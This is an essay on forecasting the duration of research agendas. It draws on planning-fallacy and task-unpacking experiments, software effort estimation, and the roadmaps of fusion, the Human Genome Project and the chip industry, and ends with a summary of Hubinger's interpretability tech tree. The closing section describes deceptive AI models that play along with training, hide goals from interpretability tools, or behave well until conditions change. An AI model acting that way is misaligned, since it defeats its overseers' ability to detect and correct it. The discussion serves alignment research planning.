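Every forecast for the audit has started from a list of steps. Psychologists and software researchers have found that making such a list usually lengthens people's time estimates, which makes them more accurate when they would have been too short and less accurate when they would have been about right.

People often underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that participants were too optimistic about a variety of their own academic and non-academic tasks, but not about other people's. When predicting their own times, participants thought about their plans instead of how long similar tasks had taken them before.

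### Unpacking a task

Kruger and Evans (2004) suspected that people underestimate how long tasks take because they don't think of all the parts. In one of Kruger and Evans's experiments, described by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, people predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates than those who answered directly. Listing the subtasks of formatting a document had the same effect. This technique, called unpacking, consistently reduced underestimation. But Peetz, Buehler and colleagues point out in *Bigger Not Better* that people in these experiments were always underestimating to begin with, so anything that raised the estimates would have looked like an improvement.

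Something similar happens when people estimate each part separately and add up the results. In three scheduling experiments, people allowed significantly more time in total for the subtasks than for the whole task. Rounding probably doesn't explain the gap, which remained when participants marked a point on a time line instead of giving a number. It was a plausible explanation because rounding every subtask up, say from seven minutes to ten, could lengthen the total, and Forsyth and Burt (2006), in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, found that most estimates for their tasks were rounded and too long.

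### Why a listed part counts for more

Kruger and Evans took their idea from support theory, an account by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler of how people judge probabilities. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and the same event can seem more or less likely depending on its description. Each description has some support $s$, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

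$$\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

If $A$ consists of the parts $A_1$ and $A_2$, naming them can only add support:

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "natural causes" has a support of 60 as an explanation for a death and "unnatural causes" has 40, so people judge the probability of natural causes to be 60%. If the question instead lists cancer, heart disease and other natural causes, with supports of 30, 25 and 35, the total is 90 and the judged probability rises to 69%, even though the facts about the death are the same.

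When people estimate durations, they add up times instead of support. Someone who estimates step C of the audit directly might picture training the test models and checking that they learned the hidden aims, and say two years. If they listed its parts first, they might also include designing the aims, waiting for computing time and redoing the first batch, and say three.

Listing the steps can raise an estimate by reminding people of parts they had overlooked, or by drawing more attention to parts they had already counted. Only the reminder gives them new information, and both effects can occur whether or not the original estimate was too short.

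### Overshooting

Peetz and colleagues tested this with spending, because they could compare predictions with what people later spent. Some participants listed their expected expenses before predicting the total, and the others predicted it directly. The first three experiments had final samples of 64, 43 and 75 people. The last two rows of the table come from a fourth experiment, with 106 students. Amounts are in the participants' own currency.

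| Spending on | Direct prediction | Actual | Prediction after listing | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A holiday | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| A week, repeated | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| A single event | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

Listing raised predictions by 51% to 117%. For a week's spending, which people underestimate, the listed predictions were almost exactly right. For weekends, holidays and single events, direct predictions were only slightly low, and the listed ones were 21% to 49% too high.

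Even the success with weekly spending is less clear than it looks, because in both experiments the people who made lists also spent more than the direct group. If they had spent the same amount, their predictions would have been about 30% too high in the first experiment and 19% too high in the second.

Listing also didn't help predict who would spend more than others. In most of the comparisons, the correlation between predicted and actual spending was about the same or lower after listing, and for weekends it fell from 0.80 to 0.19. According to Peetz and colleagues, unpacking tasks usually didn't improve this kind of accuracy in Kruger and Evans's time estimates either. So when a funder compares two agendas, the one with the more detailed list may look slower for that reason alone.

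Other studies found that unpacking made no difference. Roy (2019) cites two, and Huang (2021) found that unpacking a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy among online workers.

### Which steps go on the list

A list can even shorten an estimate. In an experiment by Sloman and colleagues, people judged "death due to disease" less likely when the question named pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis "or any other disease". They concluded that a list narrows attention to the parts it names, which lowers the judgement if those parts are weak examples.

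Hadjichristidis and colleagues found the same pattern with durations. They showed 152 students a plain text and a formatted version, and asked how long it would take to make the first look like the second. The average answer was 8.5 minutes. It fell to 6.2 minutes when the question mentioned adding italics and boldface, and rose to 12.7 when the question mentioned inserting special phonetic characters. After they controlled for computer skills, only the fall was statistically reliable.

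The position of the named step also mattered. Another 101 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date after jogging. They gave an average of 74 minutes when the question mentioned taking off their jogging clothes, the first step, and 49 when it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen, one of the last. Undressing takes about four minutes, so it can't account for the difference. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people imagine what comes after the named step in more detail than what comes before it. In a follow-up with 67 people, those given the early step reported picturing the task more fully. Naming steps that people would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower, had no reliable effect on the estimates of another 125 students.

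Nobody in these experiments carried out the task, so the results can't show which estimates were most accurate. They do show that whoever writes the list can change people's estimates. For example, people may give a shorter estimate for step B if its description includes installing software and loading the model than if it includes concepts nobody has named.

Detailed plans can also make people more optimistic. Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recounts another Christmas shopping study, in which Buehler and colleagues asked some participants to describe exactly where, when and how they would shop. Those participants expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

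A list of recipients made estimates longer and a detailed plan made them shorter. This is probably because the list shows how much there is to do, while the plan describes a shopping trip on which nothing goes wrong. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite research in which thinking concretely lengthened estimates when people thought about obstacles and shortened them when they thought about plans. A PERT network is like the plan because every step in it succeeds the first time. Drawing the failures and returns to earlier steps that GERT allows may therefore make the duration estimates more realistic, as well as the calculation.

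### Software projects

Writing software is more like research than shopping is, because the work is technical and can take months. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) asked advanced programming students to estimate how long they would take to write specific programs, both as a whole and subtask by subtask. Jørgensen reports in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* that splitting the work improved accuracy in one of their experiments but not in the other.

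The students' ranges were much too narrow. Almost half of the actual times fell in the top or bottom 1% of the range, where only about 2% should fall. Splitting the task didn't help, and neither did training in estimation or changing the wording or order of the questions. A procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did help.

Jørgensen asked seven teams from an IT consultancy, 17 professionals in all, to each estimate two real projects that had taken 1,340 and 766 hours of work. Each team estimated the activities of one project and added them up (bottom-up), and estimated the total for the other directly (top-down). The bottom-up estimates were off by 23% on average for the larger project and 31% for the smaller one, compared with 45% and 55% for the top-down estimates.

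Two top-down teams remembered similar past projects and how much work those had taken, and each was off by only 12%. The other five top-down teams were off by 67% on average, compared with 26% for all the bottom-up estimates. Jørgensen therefore recommends working bottom-up unless the estimators know of very similar projects. Bottom-up teams spent about half of their discussion understanding the project, compared with less than a third for top-down teams.

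Seven teams are too few to settle the question, and Jørgensen deliberately ran no significance tests. The teams were also used to working bottom-up. He cites an earlier study by Moløkken in which professionals who worked bottom-up were more optimistic and less accurate than those who didn't. The teams were overconfident with both methods. On average, they gave their ranges an 86% chance of containing the true figure, but 43% of the ranges did.

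### When splitting makes an estimate worse

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied when splitting a problem improves estimates. They had 280 people estimate quantities such as the area of the United States, either directly or by estimating several components and multiplying them. They measured error as a ratio, so an estimate ten times too high or too low scores 10.

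Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or above. The typical error for the area of the United States fell from 34 to 1.7, and for the yearly number of car accidents it fell from 93 to 1.9. But splitting made the estimates less accurate for three of the four smaller quantities. The worst case was the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, about 2,800, for which the typical error rose from 4.9 to 47.

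MacGregor and Armstrong name three conditions for splitting to work. The whole has to be hard to estimate, the parts have to be easier, and errors in the parts shouldn't lean the same way. The immigration problem failed the second condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total. The third matters because errors in the same direction compound when the parts are multiplied. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also warns about correlated errors and recommends combining several ways of splitting the problem.

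If the time estimates for two steps are each 20% too long, their total is only 20% too long, so the warning matters more for estimating an agenda's chance of success than for estimating how long it will take.

The duration of an agenda looks more like the immigration problem than the area of the United States, because people disagree widely about it but the number isn't too large to imagine. If so, the benefit of splitting would depend mostly on whether the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. A team could check this by asking several researchers for separate estimates of the whole audit and of each step. If their estimates of D vary as widely as their estimates of the whole audit, splitting off D has helped very little.

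### Do the results carry over to research?

The longest tasks in these experiments were Jørgensen's two projects, about eight and five months of work for one person. His result is encouraging for alignment because bottom-up estimates did better when the teams could not recall a similar project, and an alignment agenda has no close precedent. But his teams were adding up familiar pieces, such as screens for entering data. Step C of the audit is partly like that, because researchers have trained many models. Nobody has done anything much like step D, so an estimate for it is the same kind of guess as an estimate for the whole, just for a smaller task.

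Unpacking works best when people have overlooked steps they already know about, but it can't remind them of steps nobody has discovered. Even when looking just one week ahead, the students in the first spending experiment foresaw only about half of the things they bought.

In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthened time estimates only when people saw the uncertainty as a matter of chance, not as a gap in their knowledge. Uncertainty about whether a model's computations have a short explanation is a gap in knowledge, so if the result holds for researchers, listing the parts of step B would hardly change its estimate. Carney had not yet tested whether the effect carries over to actual completion times. *Backward planning* reports that unpacking also has weaker effects on tasks in the distant future and on tasks with few or easy parts. Research steps are distant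 but rarely easy, so this evidence is ambiguous.

In research, listing the steps is probably most useful for finding overlooked work, such as waiting for computing time, rather than for narrowing the range of the time estimate. The students in Connolly and Dean's study were just as overconfident after splitting their tasks, so a team should set a separate, generous range for the whole agenda.

A team that corrects its estimates using past projects also has to separate estimates made directly from those made by listing the steps. If its direct estimates need multiplying by 1.5, and listing the steps already raises them by half, applying the same correction to the listed estimates would make them 50% too long.

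## How did dated roadmaps fare in fusion, genomics and semiconductors?

The software projects in the estimation studies took months, but an alignment agenda may take decades. Three large research efforts published dated milestones covering similarly long periods. The Human Genome Project finished two years early. Chip makers reached most planned feature sizes earlier than the industry's roadmap projected. US fusion planners aimed to have a demonstration power plant running in 1998, but nobody has built one yet.

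### A fusion plan with five schedules

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the Sun. The fuel has to be heated to about 100 million degrees Celsius, at which it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. Magnetic fusion holds the plasma in place with magnetic fields, most successfully in a doughnut-shaped device called a tokamak. Researchers measure progress by the gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. A gain of 1 is breakeven, and a power plant needs more than 10.

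In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*. ERDA's planners couldn't know how much money Congress would provide, so they wrote five schedules, called Logics. Costs cover the period from 1978 until the demonstration reactor starts, in billions of 1978 dollars.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
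| I | An arbitrary level of research | Perhaps never | – |
| II | New projects wait for money | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III | Ample but limited | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Money is a secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V | Every reasonable request granted at once | Around 1990 | 20.1 |

From Logic II to Logic IV, faster schedules cost less in total because the programme would pay its running costs for fewer years. Logic V cost more because it needed more machines.

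The planners treated Logic III as the reference case. Its critical path was a chain of tokamaks, each depending on the one before. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in mid-1981, a prototype reactor in 1985, an experimental reactor that made net electricity in 1991, and the demonstration plant in 1998. The planners also worked backwards from the demonstration plant to 21 requirements, such as control of impurities, and scheduled four grades of test for each.

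They allowed for disappointing results too. In 1979 managers would rate the physics and engineering of tokamaks as good, fair or poor. Good results would lead to a demonstration plant in 1995 and pessimistic ones to a plant in 2005. A poor rating would lead to a reassessment in 1982, with no finish date. If tokamaks stalled, other ways of confining the plasma could produce a plant by 2004 or 2007. Managers could choose the next machine on only a few dates, so putting off the 1979 choice until 1983 would delay the plant by six years.

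So the plan was closer to a GERT network than to a PERT one. But the range of dates shows where the planners thought the uncertainty lay. Within Logic III, any rating better than poor moved the finish date by at most ten years, while funding could put it anywhere from 1990 to never.

### The 1980 act and the moving date

The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, passed that September, set a goal of an engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Congress found that money, "rather than technical barriers", was limiting progress. But the Department of Energy, which had absorbed ERDA, had opposed an earlier bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). In a 1979 audit, GAO had also warned that it was premature to assume that all the problems had been identified.

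The act required the budget to rise by 25% in each of 1982 and 1983 and to double within seven years, but Congress declined to provide the money. GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) reported that by 1983 the budget was 24% below the act's level. By then the department had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant. It planned a single intermediate-size machine instead, but the United States never built it.

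*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) traces how the official target date for fusion changed. In 1974 officials told Congress that a demonstration reactor would arrive in the late 1990s instead of the mid-1990s. In 1976 they said 2005 to 2010, assuming a slower budget than the one in the Logic III plan. A 1980 act moved the date up to 2000. By 1984 the Department of Energy thought practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. In 1990 it adopted a target of 2025, which it kept until 1995, and by 2000 it had no target date.

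*Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026), a polemic against the field, plots predictions of fusion's arrival against the years people made them, and concludes that a conventional magnetic reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. The predicted dates did recede, but such a plot omits the conditions attached to them. ERDA's prediction of a plant in 1998, for example, depended on funding and fair results.

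### Was it the money or the physics?

The best advocate for the money explanation is Stephen Dean, who chaired the 1976 planning committee. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), he writes that the energy crisis ended, the government never implemented the act, and no major machine followed TFTR in the United States. He also describes a 1990 advisory committee plan, which proposed the 2025 target on the assumption that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. The actual 1996 budget was $244 million.

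The budget figures support him. Magnetic fusion received about $3.4 billion from 1978 to 1990, according to Rowberg's yearly table converted to 1978 dollars. Logic III needed about $8.9 billion over those years, and the slower Logic II about $5.8 billion. By 1988 the programme was receiving roughly a fifth of what Logic III required. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) reports that funding averaged $460 million a year from 1978 to 2015, while in the 1976 plan even $1.2 billion a year was too little to produce a result.

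The missing plant is not evidence for or against the 1998 date, because the condition for that date failed in the first few years. The planners' claim that Logic I might never lead to a reactor has held up so far, but anyone who thought the physics was too hard would have made the same prediction.

TFTR is more informative because the government did pay for it. It produced its first plasma about a year and a half late, on 24 December 1982 (*First plasma at Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor*, Physics Today, 1983). In 1983 the department hoped for breakeven in 1986, but TFTR never reached it. Its best gain was about 0.3, in experiments that began in late 1993, and Congress ordered it shut in 1997. The largest tokamaks anywhere had reached a gain of about 0.6 by the time Rowberg wrote.

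Both explanations apply to TFTR's delay. According to a 2014 talk at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), budget cuts first delayed and then ended the plans to use deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture that fuses most easily. Work on handling tritium nearly stopped. Better plasma results between 1988 and 1990 revived the plans, but the 1991 version aimed for a gain of only about 0.5, half of breakeven. Funding can't explain why the target had fallen.

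In the 1970s researchers heated plasmas by firing beams of particles into them, and the temperatures they reached "briefly triggered a veritable euphoria", according to EUROfusion, the European research consortium. Then they unexpectedly found that stronger heating made the plasma lose its energy faster, which threw doubt on whether a tokamak could work as a power plant. In 1982 a German team discovered a state in which the plasma held its heat much better, but many colleagues thought it was a measurement error.

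ERDA's reference schedule had the next tokamak starting in 1979, before TFTR had run and that discovery had been made. A fully funded programme would probably have committed to a machine designed on the wrong assumptions about how well it would hold heat. The programme might have recovered quickly, since it could also have paid for repairs and second attempts. Dean thinks the ignition tokamak proposed around 1990 would probably have ignited by 2004 if the United States had built it, but nobody can test that, and he has a stake in the answer.

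Japan and the European Union provide a weaker check. By 2000 each had a considerably larger fusion programme than the United States, and neither had a demonstration plant. However, none of the three spent at the pace of Logic III.

Lack of money explains why nobody seriously tried to meet the 1998 date. The surprises suggest that a funded attempt would also have been late, but they don't show by how much. The closest thing to a test of this is a different branch of fusion research that did get its funding.

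### Ignition, ten years late

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams at a tiny capsule of fuel, which implodes and fuses before it can fly apart. The US nuclear weapons programme paid for it. For NIF, ignition means getting more energy from the fusion reaction than the laser delivers to the target.

The National Ignition Facility project began in 1995, with completion planned for 2002 at a cost of $1.1 billion. It finished in 2009 at $3.5 billion, and Congress then approved $450 million a year to run it, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility likely to miss target success date again* (2012). In 2004 Dean reported that the plan was to ignite a capsule there around 2010. A formal two-year campaign ended in September 2012 without success. Its target had been a gain of about 10, according to *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions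 and misperceptions* (2022).

The schedule had relied on computer simulations of the implosion in inertial confinement fusion (ICF), the method NIF uses. "If the [ICF] codes had been accurate", ignition would already have happened, a government official, Deeney, admitted in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*. Instead, the capsule's outer layer either failed to drive the fuel inwards fast enough or mixed with it, according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone*. A review panel quoted in that article called it "often unrealistic" to set a deadline for a particular result in discovery science.

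The government was late to ask the right question, which was how likely ignition was. For the Department of Energy's *Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012), each outside reviewer estimated the probability of ignition by the end of that year. The Polaris planners had left such a probability out of their basic model. By 2016 the prospects looked poor enough that, according to the American Institute of Physics, the question in an official report was "if" the facility could ever ignite in its current form, "and not when".

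In August 2021 one shot at the National Ignition Facility reached a gain of about 0.7, and it took more than a year to get close to that again. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of 1.5. By 2025 the best shot had a gain of just over 4, still well short of the National Ignition Campaign's target. Planners had allowed two years to reach ignition, but it took about twelve, even though the laser was already built and funding continued throughout.

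### ITER's ten-year horizon

ITER is a tokamak that an international consortium is building in southern France to produce ten times as much fusion power as it takes to heat the plasma. Design work began after the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. The partners planned to decide on construction in 1998 but didn't sign the agreement to build until 2006. Since then they have changed the schedule repeatedly.

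| Schedule set in | First operation | Years ahead | Deuterium-tritium fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 |

Physics Today's *How long is the fuse on fusion* repeated ITER's 2019 starting date and a cost of more than $10 billion. By 2021, *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* called the starting date unknown. ITER is still under construction in 2026.

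The expected wait for first operation has not shrunk in 18 years. The wait would stay constant if first operation had the same chance of happening each year, but construction work should accumulate and shorten it. The 2024 date is later partly because the milestone changed. Earlier schedules began with a brief test plasma, while the 2024 schedule begins with research on a more complete machine, which is why the fuel date slipped by only four years.

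These delays came mostly from manufacturing, assembly and the pandemic, not from surprises in the physics. Member countries manufacture the parts and ship them to France, so assembly waits for the slowest supplier, an example of merge bias. Workers also found that the edges of vacuum-vessel sections did not match well enough to weld, and that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes.

### The Human Genome Project

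The Human Genome Project aimed to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical units, called bases, in human DNA. The US National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy launched it in October 1990 and planned for it to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion.

The first plan could not have worked with 1990 technology. Reading a base cost several dollars, so reading three billion would have cost far more than the whole budget. The planners therefore spent the early years on cheaper tasks that would make the sequencing easier. They set targets for mapping recognisable landmarks along the chromosomes, sequencing small organisms such as yeast, and cutting the cost of sequencing to 50 cents a base.

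Progress on the maps was faster than expected, so the project's leaders replaced the plan in 1993, two years early. They wrote a third plan in 1998. These are some of the plans' targets.

| Target | Due | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map with landmarks 2 to 5 units apart | 1995 | 1 unit apart, September 1994 |
| Physical map with 30,000 landmarks | 1998 | 52,000, October 1998 |
| 80 million bases sequenced, all organisms | 1998 | About 290 million by October 1998 |
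| 500 million bases a year at 25 cents each | 2003 | 1,400 million at under 9 cents, November 2002 |
| 95% of the gene-containing part finished | 2003 | 99%, April 2003 |

(The units in the first row are centimorgans, which measure how often inheritance separates two places on a chromosome.)

For most of the project, the sequence itself looked unlikely to be finished on time. By October 1998, eight years into the planned fifteen, laboratories had finished about 180 million human bases, or 6% of the genome. At that pace, the rest would have taken more than a century. But nearly all the remaining work was more of the same, so its duration depended on sequencing capacity. Three billion bases take 60 years at the 1993 target of 50 million a year, six years at the 1998 target of 500 million, and about two years at the rate achieved in 2002.

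DNA sequencing reached its cost target of 50 cents a base around 1998, about three years late, but machines that ran many samples automatically were arriving by then, and the cost kept falling. Planners could tell from the cost per base alone whether the end date was still possible. Adding laboratories also helped, because different centres could work on different chromosomes at once.

Competition helped too. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. The public project's funders spent more, and its leaders moved the deadline for the finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft due in 2001. They announced the draft in June 2000 and the finished sequence in April 2003. The total cost was about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

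The Human Genome Project's definition of "finished" covered only the gene-containing part of the genome. It left out about 8% of the whole, mostly long stretches of near-identical repeats that the machines of the time could not put in order. In 2022 an international team used new machines that read much longer pieces of DNA to publish a complete sequence except for the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023. The last 8% took 19 years, compared with 13 for the first 92%. The project finished early partly because its leaders had left the hardest part out of the milestone. That was sensible, since biologists could use the 92%, but a forecast of a "complete" genome by 2003 would have been wrong by two decades.

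### The chip industry's roadmaps

In 1992 US chip companies met to agree on what the next 15 years of chip-making would require, and their trade association published the result as a national roadmap. New editions followed in 1994 and 1997. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then joined, and the roadmap became international, with the first such edition in 1999 and the last in 2016.

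Each edition contained tables of requirements, such as the width of the smallest features, with a year for every value. A cell was white if factories already had a solution, yellow if a solution was known, and red if nobody knew how to manufacture to that requirement. In every edition the cells turned red a few years ahead, which engineers called the red brick wall.

The editions allow a rough score. The last column gives the year in which Intel, then the leading manufacturer, began production.

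| Feature size (nanometres) | 1994 edition | 2001 edition | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2001 | – | 1999 |
| 130 | 2004 | 2001 | 2001 |
| 100 or 90 | 2007 | 2004 | 2003 |
| 70 or 65 | 2010 | 2007 | 2005 |
| 45 | – | 2010 | 2007 |

By this measure, the roadmaps consistently predicted dates that were too late, by up to five years. The comparison is loose because companies chose their own names for each generation, and the names gradually stopped matching any actual dimension on the chip.

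Forecasts in other rows were much less accurate. The 2001 edition projected that the fastest circuits on a chip would run at about 6.7 gigahertz in 2007 and 19 in 2013. Real processors stalled at around 3 to 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster ones produced too much heat, even though the transistors arrived early.

The largest slip was in lithography, the step that prints a circuit pattern on silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Around 2000, developers of extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses about a fourteenth of the wavelength then becoming standard, expected it to enter production in the mid-2000s. Volume production began around 2019. The principle was sound, and prototypes printed patterns by 2001. But glass absorbs this light, so the machines need mirrors, and each mirror loses about 30% of the light that reaches it, which leaves less than 3% after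 ten mirrors. The light source therefore had to be very powerful, and engineers took many years to raise its output from about 10 watts to the 250 needed for profitable production.

Chips kept improving during the delay because manufacturers put water between the lens and the silicon, which sharpens the image, and printed single layers in several passes. These methods were expensive, but they worked for more than a decade. A project with no alternative to the new light source would have finished over ten years late.

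### Forecast or coordination device?

The chip roadmap influenced when new generations of chips arrived. Each generation needs new lenses, light-sensitive chemicals, wafers and test equipment from dozens of suppliers, and none of them wants to invest years before its customers are ready. If they all expect 130 nanometres in 2004 and prepare for it, the parts arrive together, and the industry meets the date largely because everyone planned around it.

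Companies can also beat a roadmap's dates, because each can see what its rivals are planning and tries to get there first. The 1994 semiconductor roadmap allowed three years per generation, but the industry soon moved to two. The roadmap was meant to tell suppliers what to build, and calling the faster pace a forecasting error misses that purpose. The slow dates may have served it by prompting companies to compete.

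A forecast fails if the event happens at some other time, whereas a date meant to coordinate people fails if they ignore it. Such a date can be useful even if it isn't the most likely one. For example, suppliers might start work sooner for an ambitious target with a 20% chance of being met than for the median forecast.

ERDA's plan was meant as a coordination device as well. Its abstract describes it as "a tool of management", not a route to follow blindly, and each of its five Logics offered Congress a date for a given level of funding. The plan failed because Congress, the only partner that mattered, did not provide the money. Each supplier to the chip industry expected to earn money from the next generation of chips, but nobody in Congress would lose anything soon if fusion came later. The genome project had more willing funders, since a handful of agencies and one large British charity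 both set its dates and paid for the work.

Readers of a roadmap should ask who has the power to enforce its dates. Polaris managers, who may have used PERT mainly to handle outsiders, had that power over their contractors. When people without that power publish a date, it is a forecast, a request for money, or both.

### What separates the three

| | Magnetic fusion | Genome | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
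| Did planners know what kind of steps remained? | Partly; each larger machine met new physics | Yes, except for the repeats | Yes for the next few years, and later gaps in red |
| Could they measure progress? | Yes, by gain | Yes, by bases and cost per base | Yes, by feature size |
| Was the money steady? | No, it fell after the early 1980s | Yes, and it rose in 1998 | Yes, from chip sales |
| Result | No plant | Two years early | Sizes early, other targets missed |

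Fusion had a good measure of progress that anyone could follow, the fusion power produced in tokamaks. It rose by a factor of nearly a trillion over 30 years, according to Rowberg, but planners could not tell from it how hard the remaining steps were.

The three fields can't separate the effects of the other two factors, known steps and steady money, because the successes had both and magnetic fusion had neither. NIF and extreme-ultraviolet lithography help separate them. Both had enough money to continue throughout and could measure progress precisely, yet each arrived ten or more years late because of a problem that planners had thought would be easier. Sequencing the missing 8% of the genome was delayed even longer, until a new kind of machine was available. Three examples picked because they are well known don't give a reliable average, but they suggest that a single unfamiliar step can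 add a decade on its own, which is more than the total PERT estimate for the invented audit.

An alignment agenda has some steps like each of these. Building test models, step C of the audit, resembles sequencing. Teams can count the models, measure the cost of each and split the work, so a falling cost would shorten the step predictably. Unlike the genome, however, AI models change while the work is under way.

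Step D, showing that detection carries over to aims nobody planted, is more like NIF. Weapons designers could check their simulation codes against many past nuclear tests, but the codes still made wrong predictions about a small capsule under a laser. Similarly, a detector's success rate on planted aims could be a poor guide to whether it would find an aim that arose by itself. Alignment also lacks an agreed measure of distance from the goal, so researchers can't judge how close the audit is from the fact that a detector finds 80% of planted aims. In fusion, a gain of 0.3 shows how far away breakeven is.

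Alignment groups, like those in the chip industry, depend on one another's tools and test sets. A shared roadmap might help them finish compatible pieces at the same time. But they would have less reason to follow it than chip companies, which can sell every generation of chips. Donors, governments and AI companies pay for most alignment work and can't sell the intermediate results. Those funders can lose interest, as Congress did, so an alignment roadmap needs a date for each level of funding.

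The red cells are easier to copy. Marking a step "no known solution" takes almost no effort and lets readers distinguish estimates of how long work will take from guesses about when somebody will have an idea. In the audit's table, B and D would both be red. They are on different paths, so both paths to the audit include a step that nobody knows how to do.

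## What steps have interpretability researchers set out?

Steps A and B of the audit belong to interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger laid out a plan for this research that looks a lot like an activity network. He described eight levels of progress and drew an arrow wherever he thought one level required another, but he gave no dates or durations.

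### The eight levels

The levels come from three distinctions. One is what researchers do with their tools. They can inspect a finished model, watch a model during training to learn why it develops as it does, or train the model on what the tools report. Training on the reports is risky. Suppose the tools detect a goal involving gold coins, and developers train the model until the tools no longer detect it. The training may have removed the goal, or it may only have hidden it from the tools. Hubinger calls a tool robust to training if it stays accurate when developers train a model on its reports.

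Another distinction is between best-case and worst-case understanding. Best-case understanding means picking a part of the model and explaining it, for example by showing that a certain neuron detects cats. Worst-case understanding means answering a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a cat detector anywhere or, in an audit, whether it has hidden aims.

The last distinction is whether the model is deceptive. Hubinger uses the word for a model that looks aligned because it understands its training and is playing along, not for every model that is able to lie.

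| Level | What researchers could do | Builds on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of the main parts of a finished model | – |
| 2 | Explain why those parts developed during training | 1 |
| 3 | Train on the tools' reports about single parts without spoiling the tools | 2 |
| 4 | Check a whole model for a property, if the model isn't trying to hide it | 1 |
| 5 | Explain how such properties developed during training | 2 and 4 |
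| 6 | Train such properties into or out of a whole model | 3 and 5 |
| 7 | Do what level 5 requires, even if the model is trying to evade the tools | 5 |
| 8 | Train the deception out of a deceptive model | 6 and 7 |

Hubinger thought level 1 was the most likely to succeed. He saw scale as the only obstacle, and thought that more researchers using the methods of 2022 might be enough to explain a few especially important models. In Soares's terms, that is parallel work. But level 1 doesn't guarantee that researchers would find deception, which could be in the parts of a model that nobody had explained. A model that knew about the tools could also avoid thinking about deception most of the time.

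There was less work on the higher levels. For level 2 he cited induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns and form at a recognisable point in training. For level 3 he called progress "essentially nonexistent". He expected level 3 to need level 2 because training a model against an interpretability tool exploits the tool's flaws. Researchers who know why training changed a part of the model can tell whether that part became easier to understand or the change only exploited a flaw in the tool.

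At level 6, Hubinger would start to believe that solving alignment was within reach. He puts level 7 after it because he thinks a deceptive model is a harder opponent than the training process, which works in small steps that researchers could learn to follow. A deceptive model can plan. It might decide to behave well until something very strange happens, even without knowing how the tools work. He concedes that training has advantages too, including direct access to the model's internals and far more computing power.

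Levels 4 to 6 only work on models that aren't deceptive, but without level 7 nobody can tell which models those are. Hubinger proposed precursor checking, which uses level 6 to prevent something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, before any deception exists. If this works, levels 7 and 8 are unnecessary. It fails if a model can become deceptive without the precursor, and Hubinger warned that even a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself.

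### Reading the levels as a schedule

The arrows allow researchers to work on levels 2 and 4 in parallel once level 1 is done, and the longest chain up to level 6 contains four levels. But Hubinger guessed that the most achievable way to reach level 4 was through level 3, by training a model to be transparent everywhere and then checking it. In that case, all six levels must be done in sequence. Nobody claims that the levels would take equally long, but if they did, his expected route would take 50% longer than the four-level chain.

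He also warned that the levels aren't really binary and that it was "very unclear" what solving one would mean. He expected researchers to solve parts of several levels in a mixed order, and progress on the lower levels to speed up work on the higher ones.

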